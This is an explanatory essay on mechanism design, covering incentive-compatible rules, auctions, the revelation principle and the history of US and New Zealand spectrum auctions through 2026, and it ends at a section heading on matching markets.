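# Mechanism design and self-interested agents: how rules can produce good outcomes without changing what people want

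## What mechanism design is and why it leaves people's aims alone

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules would lead self-interested agents to a desirable outcome. An agent is anyone or anything that chooses between actions: a person, a firm or an AI system. A self-interested agent chooses whatever best serves its own aims, not the designer's. Those aims need not be greedy. A charity bidding for a building is self-interested in this sense. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the field the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most economists predict the results of existing institutions, whereas a designer begins with a result and looks for an institution that would produce it.

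One way to improve what a group of agents does is to change what its members want. Upbringing and appeals to public spirit work this way, and so does AI alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves. Another way is to change the rules so that pursuing their existing aims leads to better outcomes. A city with too much traffic could ask drivers to care more about one another's time. A Serious Science interview on mechanism design gives other options, none of which requires drivers to care about anyone else's journey: banning cars, charging drivers according to where they go, raising the tax on petrol, or keeping certain number plates off the road on certain days.

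Changing the rules is practical because a parliament can do it by passing a law, which it can't do with people's preferences. Hurwicz (2007) builds this into the theory in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, taking preferences, resources and technology as given and letting the designer change only the actions open to people and the consequences of those actions.

### Two firms and a tax

In economics, a game consists of agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. Suppose two firms share a river, and each can either limit its pollution, at some cost to itself, or pollute freely. In each cell below, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

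| | B restrains | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pollutes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from polluting. If B pollutes, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from polluting. Polluting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning a choice at least as good as any other, whatever the others do. The same holds for B, so both pollute and each gets 1. This is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone, since a firm that switched to restraint alone would fall from 1 to 0. Both firms would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3. Mutual restraint is also the efficient outcome, the one with the largest total gain to all the agents, because it yields 6 in total, compared with 5 when one firm pollutes and 2 when both do. Explaining this to the managers would not help, because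 each firm would still gain more by polluting.

A regulator can change these payoffs by charging a tax *t* to any firm that pollutes. Polluting then yields 5 − *t* against a restrained rival and 1 − *t* against a polluting one. Restraint is the better reply to a restrained rival when 3 > 5 − *t*, that is, when *t* exceeds 2, and the better reply to a polluter when *t* exceeds 1. A tax above 2 therefore makes restraint dominant for both firms. A tax below 1 changes neither firm's behaviour. Between 1 and 2, each firm wants to pollute only if the other does not, so the likely result is one clean firm and one dirty one. With a tax of 3, both firms restrain even though they care about profit as much as before, and each earns 3 while the treasury collects nothing.

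The tax and its conditions form a mechanism, a set of rules that determines what agents may do and what outcome follows from their actions. Hurwicz distinguishes the mechanism, which determines physical facts such as who pollutes and who pays, from the game, which also includes how much each agent likes those facts. Legislation changes the mechanism directly and changes the payoffs only through the mechanism. The agents' aims still matter. The tax works because the firms dislike losing money and because polluting is worth no more than 2 to either of them. A regulator who did not know how much polluting was worth to the firms could easily set the tax too low.

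### When the designer lacks information

Private information is what an agent knows and the designer does not, such as how much the agent values a thing. Without it there would be little to design. Maskin points out that a government that knew the best choice of public projects could pass a law requiring it, and an auctioneer who knew which bidder valued an asset most could give it to that bidder. But the people who hold the information have reasons to distort it. A firm will exaggerate what it would cost to cut back if a higher figure lowers its tax. A mechanism is incentive compatible when telling the truth, or doing as asked, is in each agent's interest.

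Auctions are a clear example. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount of the bid. Someone who values a painting at 100 and bids 100 gains nothing by winning, so sensible bidders bid less than their true value, and how much less depends on what they think others will bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey solved a simple case in which each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range starting at zero. With *N* bidders, each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of their true value, which is half with two bidders and 80% with five.

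Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder get the item and pay the second-highest bid. The table shows how this rule affects a bidder who values the painting at 100.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 80 | Gain from bidding 100 | Gain from bidding 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 0 (loses the painting) | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding below the true value never lowers the price, because a rival's bid sets it, and sometimes loses a painting that was worth buying. Bidding above the true value changes the result only when the bidder wins at a price over 100, which is more than the painting is worth to them. Honest bidding is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best strategy whatever others bid, and the painting goes to whoever values it most. Bidders also don't need to study the competition. In the simple case above, the seller loses nothing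 on average by accepting the second bid, because the two kinds of auction bring the same average price. With two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 100, that average is about 33.

Vickrey acknowledged that his argument holds only under certain conditions. Bidders must not collude, because two rivals can lower the price by agreeing that one of them will bid low. A dishonest seller could also submit a false bid just below the highest one to raise the price. Vickrey's remedy was to have a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids, which makes the auction depend on someone outside it. The argument also covers only the sale of a single object, and selling several at once, as governments do with radio licences, brings further difficulties.

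Similar reasoning applies to public goods, which one person can use without keeping them from others. Before 1970, economists generally believed that no rule could supply such goods efficiently, because people would understate what the goods were worth to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes how Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves showed otherwise in the early 1970s. Suppose that a bridge costs 100 and three people report that it is worth 50, 40 and 30 to them. The total of 120 exceeds the cost, so the bridge is built. Each person pays the cost minus the sum of what the others reported: 30, 20 and 10. A person's own report affects whether the bridge is built but not what that person pays for it, so honesty is again a dominant strategy. However, the payments total 60, which is 40 less than the bridge costs. In general this mechanism does not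 balance its budget, which the Academy considers its main drawback.

### The revelation principle

A designer could try sealed bids, open bids, haggling, several rounds of offers and too many other procedures to examine them all. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. It states that for any outcome agents reach in equilibrium under any mechanism, an incentive-compatible mechanism can reach the same outcome by asking agents to report their private information, which they then do honestly.

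The proof starts with any mechanism in which the agents have settled into an equilibrium, where each does the best it can given what it knows, even if that means bluffing. It then adds a trustworthy mediator, to whom each agent reports in confidence. The mediator works out what each agent would have done in the original mechanism, bluffs included, does it on that agent's behalf, and applies the original rules. If all the reports are true, the outcome is the same as before. An agent can't do better by lying, because a lie would only make the mediator act as it would for an agent with different information. The agent could have acted that way in the original mechanism, and in equilibrium it had nothing to gain by doing so. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, remarks that anyone who gained by lying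 to the mediator would have gained by lying to himself in the original mechanism.

His lecture includes an example with numbers. A seller values an object at either 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100. All four combinations are equally likely, and each party knows only its own value. A mediator offers to set the price halfway between the values they report. If the seller's true value is 0 and the buyer is honest, an honest report from the seller leads to a price of 10 or 50, for an average profit of 30. Claiming 80 loses the sale to the low-value buyer but brings 90 from the high-value buyer, for an average profit of 45, so the seller lies. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest, so the object sells only when the buyer values it at 100, at a price of 90. The mediator could have produced the same outcome by announcing a take-it-or-leave-it price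 of 90 at the start, and neither party would have had a reason to lie.

Economists can also use the principle to prove that a result is impossible. If no honest mechanism can reach it, no mechanism can. In Myerson's example, even the best rule has a one-in-twelve chance of failing to produce a sale that would benefit both sides. He and Mark Satterthwaite had proved a broader version in 1983. They showed that when one buyer and one seller have private values that could fall anywhere in the same range, no mechanism that leaves both free to walk away can capture all the gains from trade. Some losses from private information will therefore occur under any rules, so a failed negotiation doesn't prove that the rules were bad.

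An incentive-compatible mechanism has an honest equilibrium, but it may also have worse ones, and agents could end up in one of those. Maskin's best-known work concerns when a designer can rule out the worse equilibria. The proof also relies on a mediator who uses the reports exactly as promised. That condition is hard to meet in some settings, such as when AI systems report on themselves to the companies that built them.

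Dominant strategies are harder to find. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite two years later studied rules that choose among three or more outcomes without using chance, where people may rank the outcomes in any order. They proved that honest ranking can be a dominant strategy for everyone under such a rule only if one person is a dictator whose favourite always wins. This result doesn't apply to second-price auctions because each bidder cares only about getting the item and paying less for it.

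### From Adam Smith to the 2007 Nobel prize

The idea that self-interest can serve the public goes back at least to Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish economist. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2007), his metaphor of the invisible hand refers to how a market "under ideal conditions" allocates scarce resources efficiently. Mechanism design grew more directly out of a 1930s debate about whether central planning could do as well. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that planners could reproduce the results of a free market and also correct its failures, which seemed a strong point during the Great Depression. Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. In a 1945 passage that Myerson quotes, Hayek argued that the economic problem is how to use "knowledge not given to anyone in its totality". Each person knows a little about local needs and resources,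 and an economic system has to combine that knowledge.

Neither side could settle the matter. Myerson explains that economists could show that free markets were efficient under some conditions, but not that a command economy would do any worse. Key terms such as "decentralization" had no agreed meaning. Leonid Hurwicz, who had followed the dispute, set out to define them. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a preset rule turns them into an outcome. A stock exchange and a planning ministry both fit this description, so economists could compare them on the same terms. In 1972 he added the concept of incentive compatibility. He also proved that, in a standard economy where people exchange goods, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and also guarantee an outcome that can't be made better for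 one person without harming another. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson won the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the foundations of mechanism design.

Maskin reports a broad consensus that Hayek and Mises were right to favor markets in settings with many buyers and sellers and no significant effects on third parties. In other settings, a designer can generally improve on the market. Myerson's models offer some support for both private and collective ownership. A large personal stake in the enterprise helps motivate a manager to work hard unobserved, which is an argument against collective ownership. But a state that owns all the capital may get more honest answers about whether a manager is competent, because an incompetent manager gains nothing by pretending.

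### What markets need from the law

The theorem that competitive markets are efficient rests on conditions that *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) calls unrealistic. Competition must be perfect and information freely available. The goods must be private, so that one person's consumption excludes another's, and production and consumption must have no environmental effects. Environmental effects, such as the pollution in the river game, are one kind of external effect, meaning a harm or benefit to someone who had no say in the choice. Hurwicz points out a further assumption that is easier to miss, which is that somebody enforces contracts and prevents collusion.

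The law does much of this work, as the two firms on the river show. A property right is an enforceable claim to use a thing, keep others from it and transfer it. If each firm held a right to clean water, the other would have to buy permission to pollute. Starting from restraint by both firms, that permission would be worth 2 to the buyer (whose payoff would rise from 3 to 5) but would cost the owner 3, so there would be no sale and the river would stay clean. The firms could instead sign a contract, an agreement that a court will enforce, in which each promises restraint and owes the other a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise. Both would gladly sign, since they would get 3 each instead of 1. A liability rule requires whoever harms another to pay for the harm, even without a prior agreement. A firm that polluted alone would take 5, pay 3 in damages and keep 2, which is less than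 the 3 it would get if both firms showed restraint. Contracts suit two firms that know each other, but they are much less practical for a factory with thousands of people living downstream, where liability or a tax works better.

Who holds a right at the start can also matter. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, if bargaining cost nothing, people would trade their way to an efficient outcome from any starting point. Myerson treats private information as one source of the costs that Coase set aside. In his example of a buyer and seller, no rule could guarantee an efficient sale when the person who valued the object at 0 or 80 owned it. If the other person, who values it at 20 or 100, owns it from the start, a mediator need only propose a price of 50. Both accept only when the owner's value is 20 and the other's is 80, which is the one case in which the object should change hands.

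None of these arrangements enforces itself. Hurwicz rejects the view of some economists that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because nobody gains by departing from it. He argues that this view covers only legal moves, whereas a firm that owes a pollution tax may also discharge its waste at night. If inspectors catch half of all polluters, a tax of 3 costs a polluter 1.5 on average, which is no longer enough to make restraint dominant. The tax would have to exceed 4. The term "institution" is therefore useful for a lasting set of rules together with the means of enforcing them.

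The inspectors may take bribes, and so may their supervisors. Hurwicz does not think that this leads to an endless chain of guardians. Voters can dismiss a corrupt official, and ambition can lead some officials to prosecute others. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials, several of them seeking higher office, set up a sting operation and prosecuted them. He also believes there are people, whom he calls "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the standing to discourage it in others, and he says that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. He thinks self-interest can sometimes be enough without such people, but that whether a rule is enforceable still depends on what the members of a society want. He gives the example of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol,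 which the authorities never managed to enforce effectively.

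## Radio spectrum: owning, trading and auctioning licences

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls and mobile data. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so each has external effects on the other. For most of the twentieth century, the United States managed this interference by having officials decide who could transmit and for what purpose. Rival applicants for a licence argued their cases at a hearing, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) picked the one it thought would best serve the public. The licence allowed its holder to provide only a particular service, such as television.

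### Coase's proposal

In 1943 the US Supreme Court reasoned that the government had to control the airwaves because only a limited number of stations could operate without interference. Ronald Coase disagreed in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He pointed out that land and labour are also scarce, and that prices determine who gets them. He proposed that the government sell rights to frequencies and let the owners trade, share or combine them. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (2011), Hazlett, Porter and Smith recount that regulators, industry officials and academic experts were hostile to the idea, and that its critics thought frequencies could not be property. Coase argued that some interference is worth tolerating, because the aim "should be to maximize output".

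Suppose station A earns 60 from evening broadcasts that cost a neighbouring station, B, 100 in lost listeners. If A has the right to broadcast, B can pay it 80 to go off the air in the evenings, which leaves each of them 20 better off. If B has the right to a clear signal, A stays off the air, because permission would cost it at least 100 and earn it only 60. The evenings go to the more valuable use in both cases, but each station is better off when it starts with the right.

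The economist George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. It depends on clear property rights and costless bargaining. Hazlett and colleagues think the name has misled people, because Coase wanted economists to compare the real costs of markets and regulation, neither of which is zero. Historians disagree about how clearly Coase saw the importance of bargaining costs in 1959. In the 1980s the United States came close to testing the theorem when it gave valuable licences to people chosen at random, who could then sell them.

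### Lotteries and resale

Mobile phones attracted far more licence applicants than hearings could handle. Congress authorised lotteries for some licences in 1982, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*. The FCC set a period for applications, threw out the unqualified ones and drew a winner from the rest. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024), the FCC economist Evan Kwerel recalls about 400,000 applications for the least valuable cellular licences. Anyone could enter, including flight attendants and dentists, and the companies that built the networks bought their licences from the winners. In a television transcript reposted by Catalyst House, the MIT economist Jerry Hausman describes a dentist who won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it a week later for $40 million.

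If resale had been quick and easy, the lotteries would have affected only who got rich. Bazelon, Beider and Moore (1997), in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a Congressional Budget Office study, put some of the windfalls in the tens of millions of dollars. But resale was slow and awkward, partly because the FCC required winners to build a system before selling the licence. RCR Wireless describes how McCaw Cellular, a company assembling a large network, became the winners' partner, paid for construction and later bought them out. A company that wanted to cover a whole region had to make many such deals, and an owner whose licence filled the last gap could demand a large part of the value of the whole network. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, warn that because of such holdouts, resale can take years or fail to get licences to the best users.

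The FCC told Congress in 1997 that awarding a licence took an average of 720 days by hearing, 412 by lottery and 233 by auction, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. These figures understate the delay under lotteries because they leave out the time winners then spent selling the licences to the companies that would use them. The overall loss is harder to estimate. McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, sees little reason to believe that the licences ended up with the companies that valued them most, and adds that many changed hands only through mergers. This is an economist's judgement rather than a measurement, though a theorem supports it.

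### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller have private values and are both free to walk away, no rules can guarantee that they capture every gain from trade on their own. The theorem applies to a licence's owner and a possible buyer if their values are independent and the ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. In that case, only money from an outsider can guarantee that the licence goes to whoever values it more.

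The reasoning is easiest to follow when the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale should happen only when *v* is higher than *c*, and it then creates a gain of *v* − *c*. The average available gain over all possible pairs of values is 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero.

If every worthwhile sale goes through, a buyer with value *v* gets the licence with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could claim to have value *v* and keep the difference whenever a sale took place. To remove this incentive to lie, the mechanism must let the buyer's expected profit rise with their value at a rate equal to the probability of a sale. A buyer with value *v* must therefore expect a profit of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument,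 the seller must expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider must supply the other 1/6. One way to do this is to charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value whenever a sale takes place, with the outsider covering the difference.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. The best rule for this case allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This can be achieved by having both parties write down a price and trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that achieves it, a buyer with value *v* writes 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value *c* writes 2*c*/3 + 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52, so they don't trade and miss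 a gain of 0.2. Seven in sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, so the rule still secures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

Other distributions of values can lead to larger losses. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best unsubsidised rule always secures at least half of the possible gains and that no higher guarantee is possible. Losses shrink in larger markets, though this was little help to a company that needed the licence for one particular city. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a rule that McAfee devised in 1992 for markets with many buyers and sellers, which gives up at most the least profitable of the worthwhile trades.

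The theorem can apply even to a dentist who has no use for a phone network. A licence is worth at least what the next buyer might pay for it, and the dentist and the operator could hold different information about that. If everyone knew that the licence was worthless to the dentist, any operator could get it for a small sum. McAfee notes that repeated bargaining eventually gets the licence to whoever values it most, though the delay is itself a loss.

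He also points out that the government could have avoided the problem, but only before it gave the cellular licences away. It had no use for them, so it had no private value to hide. An ascending auction with no minimum price would have given each licence to the bidder who valued it most, without a subsidy.

### New Zealand's second-price sales

New Zealand created tradable spectrum rights by law in 1989 and began selling them in 1990. It sold each licence separately by sealed bid, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. The economist John McMillan reported the results in *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994). One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The sales raised about NZ$36 million, although advisers had forecast around NZ$250 million.

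Newspapers could print both numbers, so the public saw how much revenue the government had missed. The low prices did not prove that the wrong firms had won, because the government had set no minimum prices, and without them a second-price auction raises little when there is only one serious bidder. Selling the licences separately was a more basic flaw. Vickrey's argument for honest bidding covers a single object, but a company that wanted one of several similar television licences had to guess which to bid on. It could win too many if it bid on them all, or bid on just one and win none while a rival got an identical licence for less.

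### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule

There is a way to extend honest bidding to several objects at once. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, works as follows.

1. Each bidder reports what every package of licences is worth to them.
2. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. For each winner, the auctioneer works out the highest total that the other bidders could have had if that winner had stayed away.
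4. The winner pays this amount minus what the others get in the chosen allocation.

Each winner pays an amount equal to the loss that their presence causes the other bidders. With a single object, that is the second-highest bid. A winner's profit is their own value plus the value the others receive, minus the total the others could have had without them. That total does not depend on the winner's report, so every bidder wants the auctioneer to maximise the bidder's own true value plus the reported values of the others. The auctioneer will do this if the bidder reports honestly, which makes honesty a dominant strategy.

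The payment rule can raise little or no money when some bidders want licences only as a package. Suppose that A offers 10 for two licences together and nothing for one alone, while B and C each offer 10 for a single licence. B and C win, because giving them one licence each creates the most value, 20. Without B, the others could get a total value of at most 10, from either A or C. With B present, the others still get 10, all of it C's. B therefore pays 10 − 10 = 0, and so does C, so the government earns nothing from two licences for which A offered 10.

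*Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) explains what goes wrong in a version of this example. VCG gives each bidder a profit equal to the amount by which total value would fall without that bidder. Total value would fall by 10 without B and by 10 without C, so together they receive the full 20 and the seller gets nothing. Yet removing both would also reduce total value by only 10, because A would take their place. In such cases the outcome is unstable, because the seller and A would both do better with a private deal at a price of, say, 5. An outcome lies in the core when no group of participants could do better by trading among themselves, so this one is outside the core.

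Revenue can also fall as bids rise. In the table, A's offer stays at 10 while the amount B and C each offer for one licence changes.

| Offer from B and from C | Each pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom, two American auction theorists, made this a central objection to VCG and used similar examples to raise others. An extra bidder can reduce revenue. Without C, either A or B wins and pays 10, but when C joins, revenue falls to zero. Losers can profit by colluding. If B and C each value a licence at only 4, they lose to A by bidding honestly, but if both bid 10, they win and pay nothing. A single company that values the pair at 8 could do the same by entering under two names. *Ascending Proxy Auctions* adds that honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy when bidders have limited budgets. VCG can also be impractical,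 because ten licences can form 1,023 packages and each bidder has to value all of them.

These faults are hard to fix. Maniyar notes that, across a wide range of possible valuations, VCG is the only rule that is efficient, makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, never leaves a bidder worse off for taking part and never pays anyone to bid. A designer who wants more revenue has to give up one of those properties. In *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (2001), Ausubel and Milgrom proposed an auction with rising package bids whose outcome is in the core when bidders bid straightforwardly. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) reports that Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries have since sold spectrum through auctions that choose prices in the core. In the example, B and C would have to pay at least 10 between them. Each then has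 a reason to bid less so that the other pays more, which means honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy.

### The 1994 auctions

The FCC began selling licences before most of this debate. Congress gave it the authority to auction them in 1993, partly to reduce the budget deficit, but nobody at the agency had run an auction. Kwerel drafted a proposal that cited academic work on auctions, and telephone companies began hiring the economists he had cited. Milgrom and his Stanford colleague Robert Wilson proposed a simultaneous multiple-round auction, and McAfee independently did the same. When critics called the design too complicated, Milgrom paid an assistant to program it in two spreadsheets and gave Kwerel the disk.

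In this design every licence is on sale at once. Companies bid in rounds and see the results of each, and bidding stays open on every licence until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them. A company can switch to a similar licence if its first choice becomes expensive, or watch the total price of a region it is assembling, neither of which was possible in New Zealand. The design doesn't make honest bidding a dominant strategy, and a company could still win half a region and find the other half too expensive. The FCC accepted these faults because bidders could follow the rules and see the prices.

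The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million, and bids in the first round exceeded $100 million. The next large sale raised $7.7 billion for 99 mobile phone licences. Hazlett and colleagues count 73 auctions, 27,484 licences and $52.6 billion in payments by the end of 2008.

One sale went badly because of its payment terms. The FCC reserved the "C block" for small businesses and businesses owned by women or minorities, and let winners pay over ten years at low interest. They bid $10.2 billion, or $1.35 per megahertz (a unit of frequency) for each person covered, compared with 51 cents in the earlier sale to larger companies. A bidder who could pay later was in effect buying an option to keep the licence if its value rose and default if it fell. Several winners defaulted. Pocket Communications sought bankruptcy protection while owing $1.3 billion, and the largest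 winner, NextWave, also went bankrupt. The FCC tried to take back NextWave's licences, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law did not allow it, so the FCC could not use the threat of repossession to make bankrupt winners pay. The spectrum lay mostly unused during the dispute.

### Signalling through bids

Open bidding in rounds also let rivals communicate. Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied this in *Collusive Bidding* (2000), using the FCC's 1996–97 sale of three further blocks of mobile licences. Two companies, US West and McLeod, were competing for the licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was number 378 on the FCC's list. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. Most bids were in round thousands, so McLeod could tell from the last three digits that it was being punished for bidding on Rochester, and it stopped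 bidding there. Cramton and Schwartz found that only a few bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum on sale and paid significantly less for it than others.

When there were only two bidders, they could coordinate through their bids without a code. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes a 1999 German sale of ten blocks of spectrum in which each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Raising 18.18 million by 10% gives almost exactly 20 million, and its rival, T-Mobil, understood this as an offer to split the blocks evenly at that price. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper five and left the rest alone, and the auction ended after two rounds.

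Neither pair had signed an agreement, which made prosecution difficult. The FCC responded mainly by changing the mechanism. It limited bidders to a menu of amounts, which removed the spare digits, and in later auctions it hid the bidders' identities until the end. These changes had a drawback, because honest bidders also learn from seeing who values what. The menu would not have stopped Mannesmann's offer, which needed only two round numbers. Klemperer's broader advice is to attract more bidders and to consider sealed bids, which rivals cannot see and respond to during the auction.

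### Buying back television channels

Auctions determined who held mobile licences, but officials still decided how much spectrum went to phones and how much to television. Coase had wanted owners to make that choice too. By 2010 many television frequencies would have been worth more to mobile companies. Hazlett and colleagues report that about 83% of local television channels carried no broadcast, because the FCC left wide gaps to prevent interference. But phones and television can't share neighbouring frequencies, so a mobile company would have had to buy out many stations across the country to get a usable block, and any one of them could have held out for a higher price.

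According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the FCC's incentive auction of 2016–17, which Congress authorised in 2012, was the first to move spectrum from one use to another. In a reverse auction, the FCC first offered each station a price for going off the air and lowered it round by round. A station could drop out at any time and keep broadcasting, but the FCC could move it to a different channel. When no channel was left for a station to move to, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought it out. A forward auction then sold the cleared frequencies to mobile companies. If their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC lowered the amount of spectrum it aimed to clear and ran both auctions again.

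The first three attempts failed. The FCC began by trying to clear 126 megahertz, but the stations' prices totalled about $86 billion and the mobile companies offered about $23 billion. The auction succeeded at 84 megahertz. *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (Mackenzie and Trudeau, 2026) puts the cost of the broadcast rights at about $10.1 billion and the revenue at about $19.8 billion. The mobile companies received 70 megahertz, and the rest went to gaps between services and to unlicensed uses. The bids determined the boundary between television and phones, so no official had to estimate it.

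*Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions* explains that checking whether the remaining stations would fit belongs to a class of computing problems in which the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of stations. The auction needed an answer within about a minute. Milgrom recalls that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown cut the median time from over five minutes to a seventh of a second, and that the whole design depended on that speed.

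The power to move stations mattered as much as the prices. Nearly a thousand stations that had not sold had to change channels, with a public fund to pay their costs. Because stations could be moved, one that refused to sell could seldom block the sale of everyone else's frequencies. Private owners of the kind Coase proposed would have had to bargain one by one for the same result.

The auction also provided a real example of VCG charging winners nothing. After the main bidding, the FCC used VCG to decide which frequencies each winner would receive. Maniyar reports that in one area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid a total of $12.2 million for their preferred blocks and paid nothing. Dish Network had bid about $237,000 for one of those blocks and received another. The lost revenue was trivial compared with the auction's $19.8 billion. The FCC had chosen VCG for this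 stage partly so that bidders would spend their money in the main auction.

### Why people bid more honestly against a clock

In the reverse auction, a station with a single licence only had to stay in while the price was above what its broadcasts were worth to it and leave when the price fell below that. Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) explains why this is easier than sealed bidding. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, whenever an agent might abandon it, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it.

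In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. A bidder who values a painting at 100 gets nothing by leaving at 60, can't lose by staying until 100, and can't gain by staying longer, so the bidder doesn't have to think about the others. But in a sealed second-price auction, an honest bid of 100 could bring nothing, while a bid of 120 could win at a price of 10, for a profit of 90. The honest bid would have won at the same price, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

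Li tested the difference in a laboratory, where groups of four people bid for real money in either a clock auction or a sealed second-price auction. Standard theory predicts the same honest bids in both, but bids in the sealed auctions were on average more than twice as far from the bidders' true values as in the clock auctions, and the gap persisted after several rounds of practice. Li also had groups choose prizes in a random order of priority. About 36% of games produced a different outcome than honest rankings would have when everyone submitted a full ranking in advance, compared with about 7% when people picked a prize on their turn.

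Later work supports Li's result more than the explanation for it. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated the auction experiment in *Obviousness Around the Clock* (2022) and added formats between Li's two. People bid more honestly when they watched a clock run after submitting a sealed bid, and more honestly still when they could also see others drop out. Letting them bid as the clock rose, the step that makes honesty obviously dominant, had no significant effect of its own. A clock may therefore work mostly by showing people how the price is set. Under either explanation, a designer can't rely on a proof that honest bidding is the best strategy if the bidders can't follow it.

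### US auctions since 2025

The FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023, and Congress restored it in July 2025. The agency must now sell at least 800 megahertz by 2034, according to Neenan's *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (2026). Its first sale in four years ran from 2 to 23 June 2026, under a separate authorisation that Congress had granted during the lapse. According to the FCC's *Auction 113*, seven of the 17 qualified bidders won all 200 licences between them after 72 rounds, for a total of $3.57 billion.

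These licences were left over from a 2014 auction, after winning bidders defaulted or withdrew, as Telecompetitor's *FCC's AWS-3 spectrum auction* explains. Two companies backed by Dish had held most of them. The companies gave them up after the FCC decided that Dish controlled both and refused them $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. Because of this dispute over eligibility, spectrum that bidders had valued highly in 2014 stayed with the government for more than a decade. Up to $3.3 billion of the new auction's proceeds will pay operators to replace equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*.

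Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* lists the winning bids from the 2026 auction: Verizon bid $3.16 billion for 82 licences, T-Mobile $278 million for 102 and AT&T $121 million for ten. Together they accounted for more than 99% of the money. An auction can show who will pay most for a licence but not why. McAfee pointed out in 1999 that a monopolist should outbid any newcomer, because keeping its monopoly is worth more than a newcomer could earn by competing with it. Such bids may be efficient for the bidders and still leave customers worse off, which is why the FCC has at times capped how much spectrum one company can hold. The 2026 results don't show whether any bidder had this motive.

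The next sale will again require existing users to move. It covers 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, which satellite companies now use, and will start on 27 April 2027, with a legal deadline of 4 July, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. The existing users, who know their relocation costs better than the FCC does, have told it that moving will cost $4.33 billion, as Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*.

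## Hospital jobs and kidneys: matching without prices

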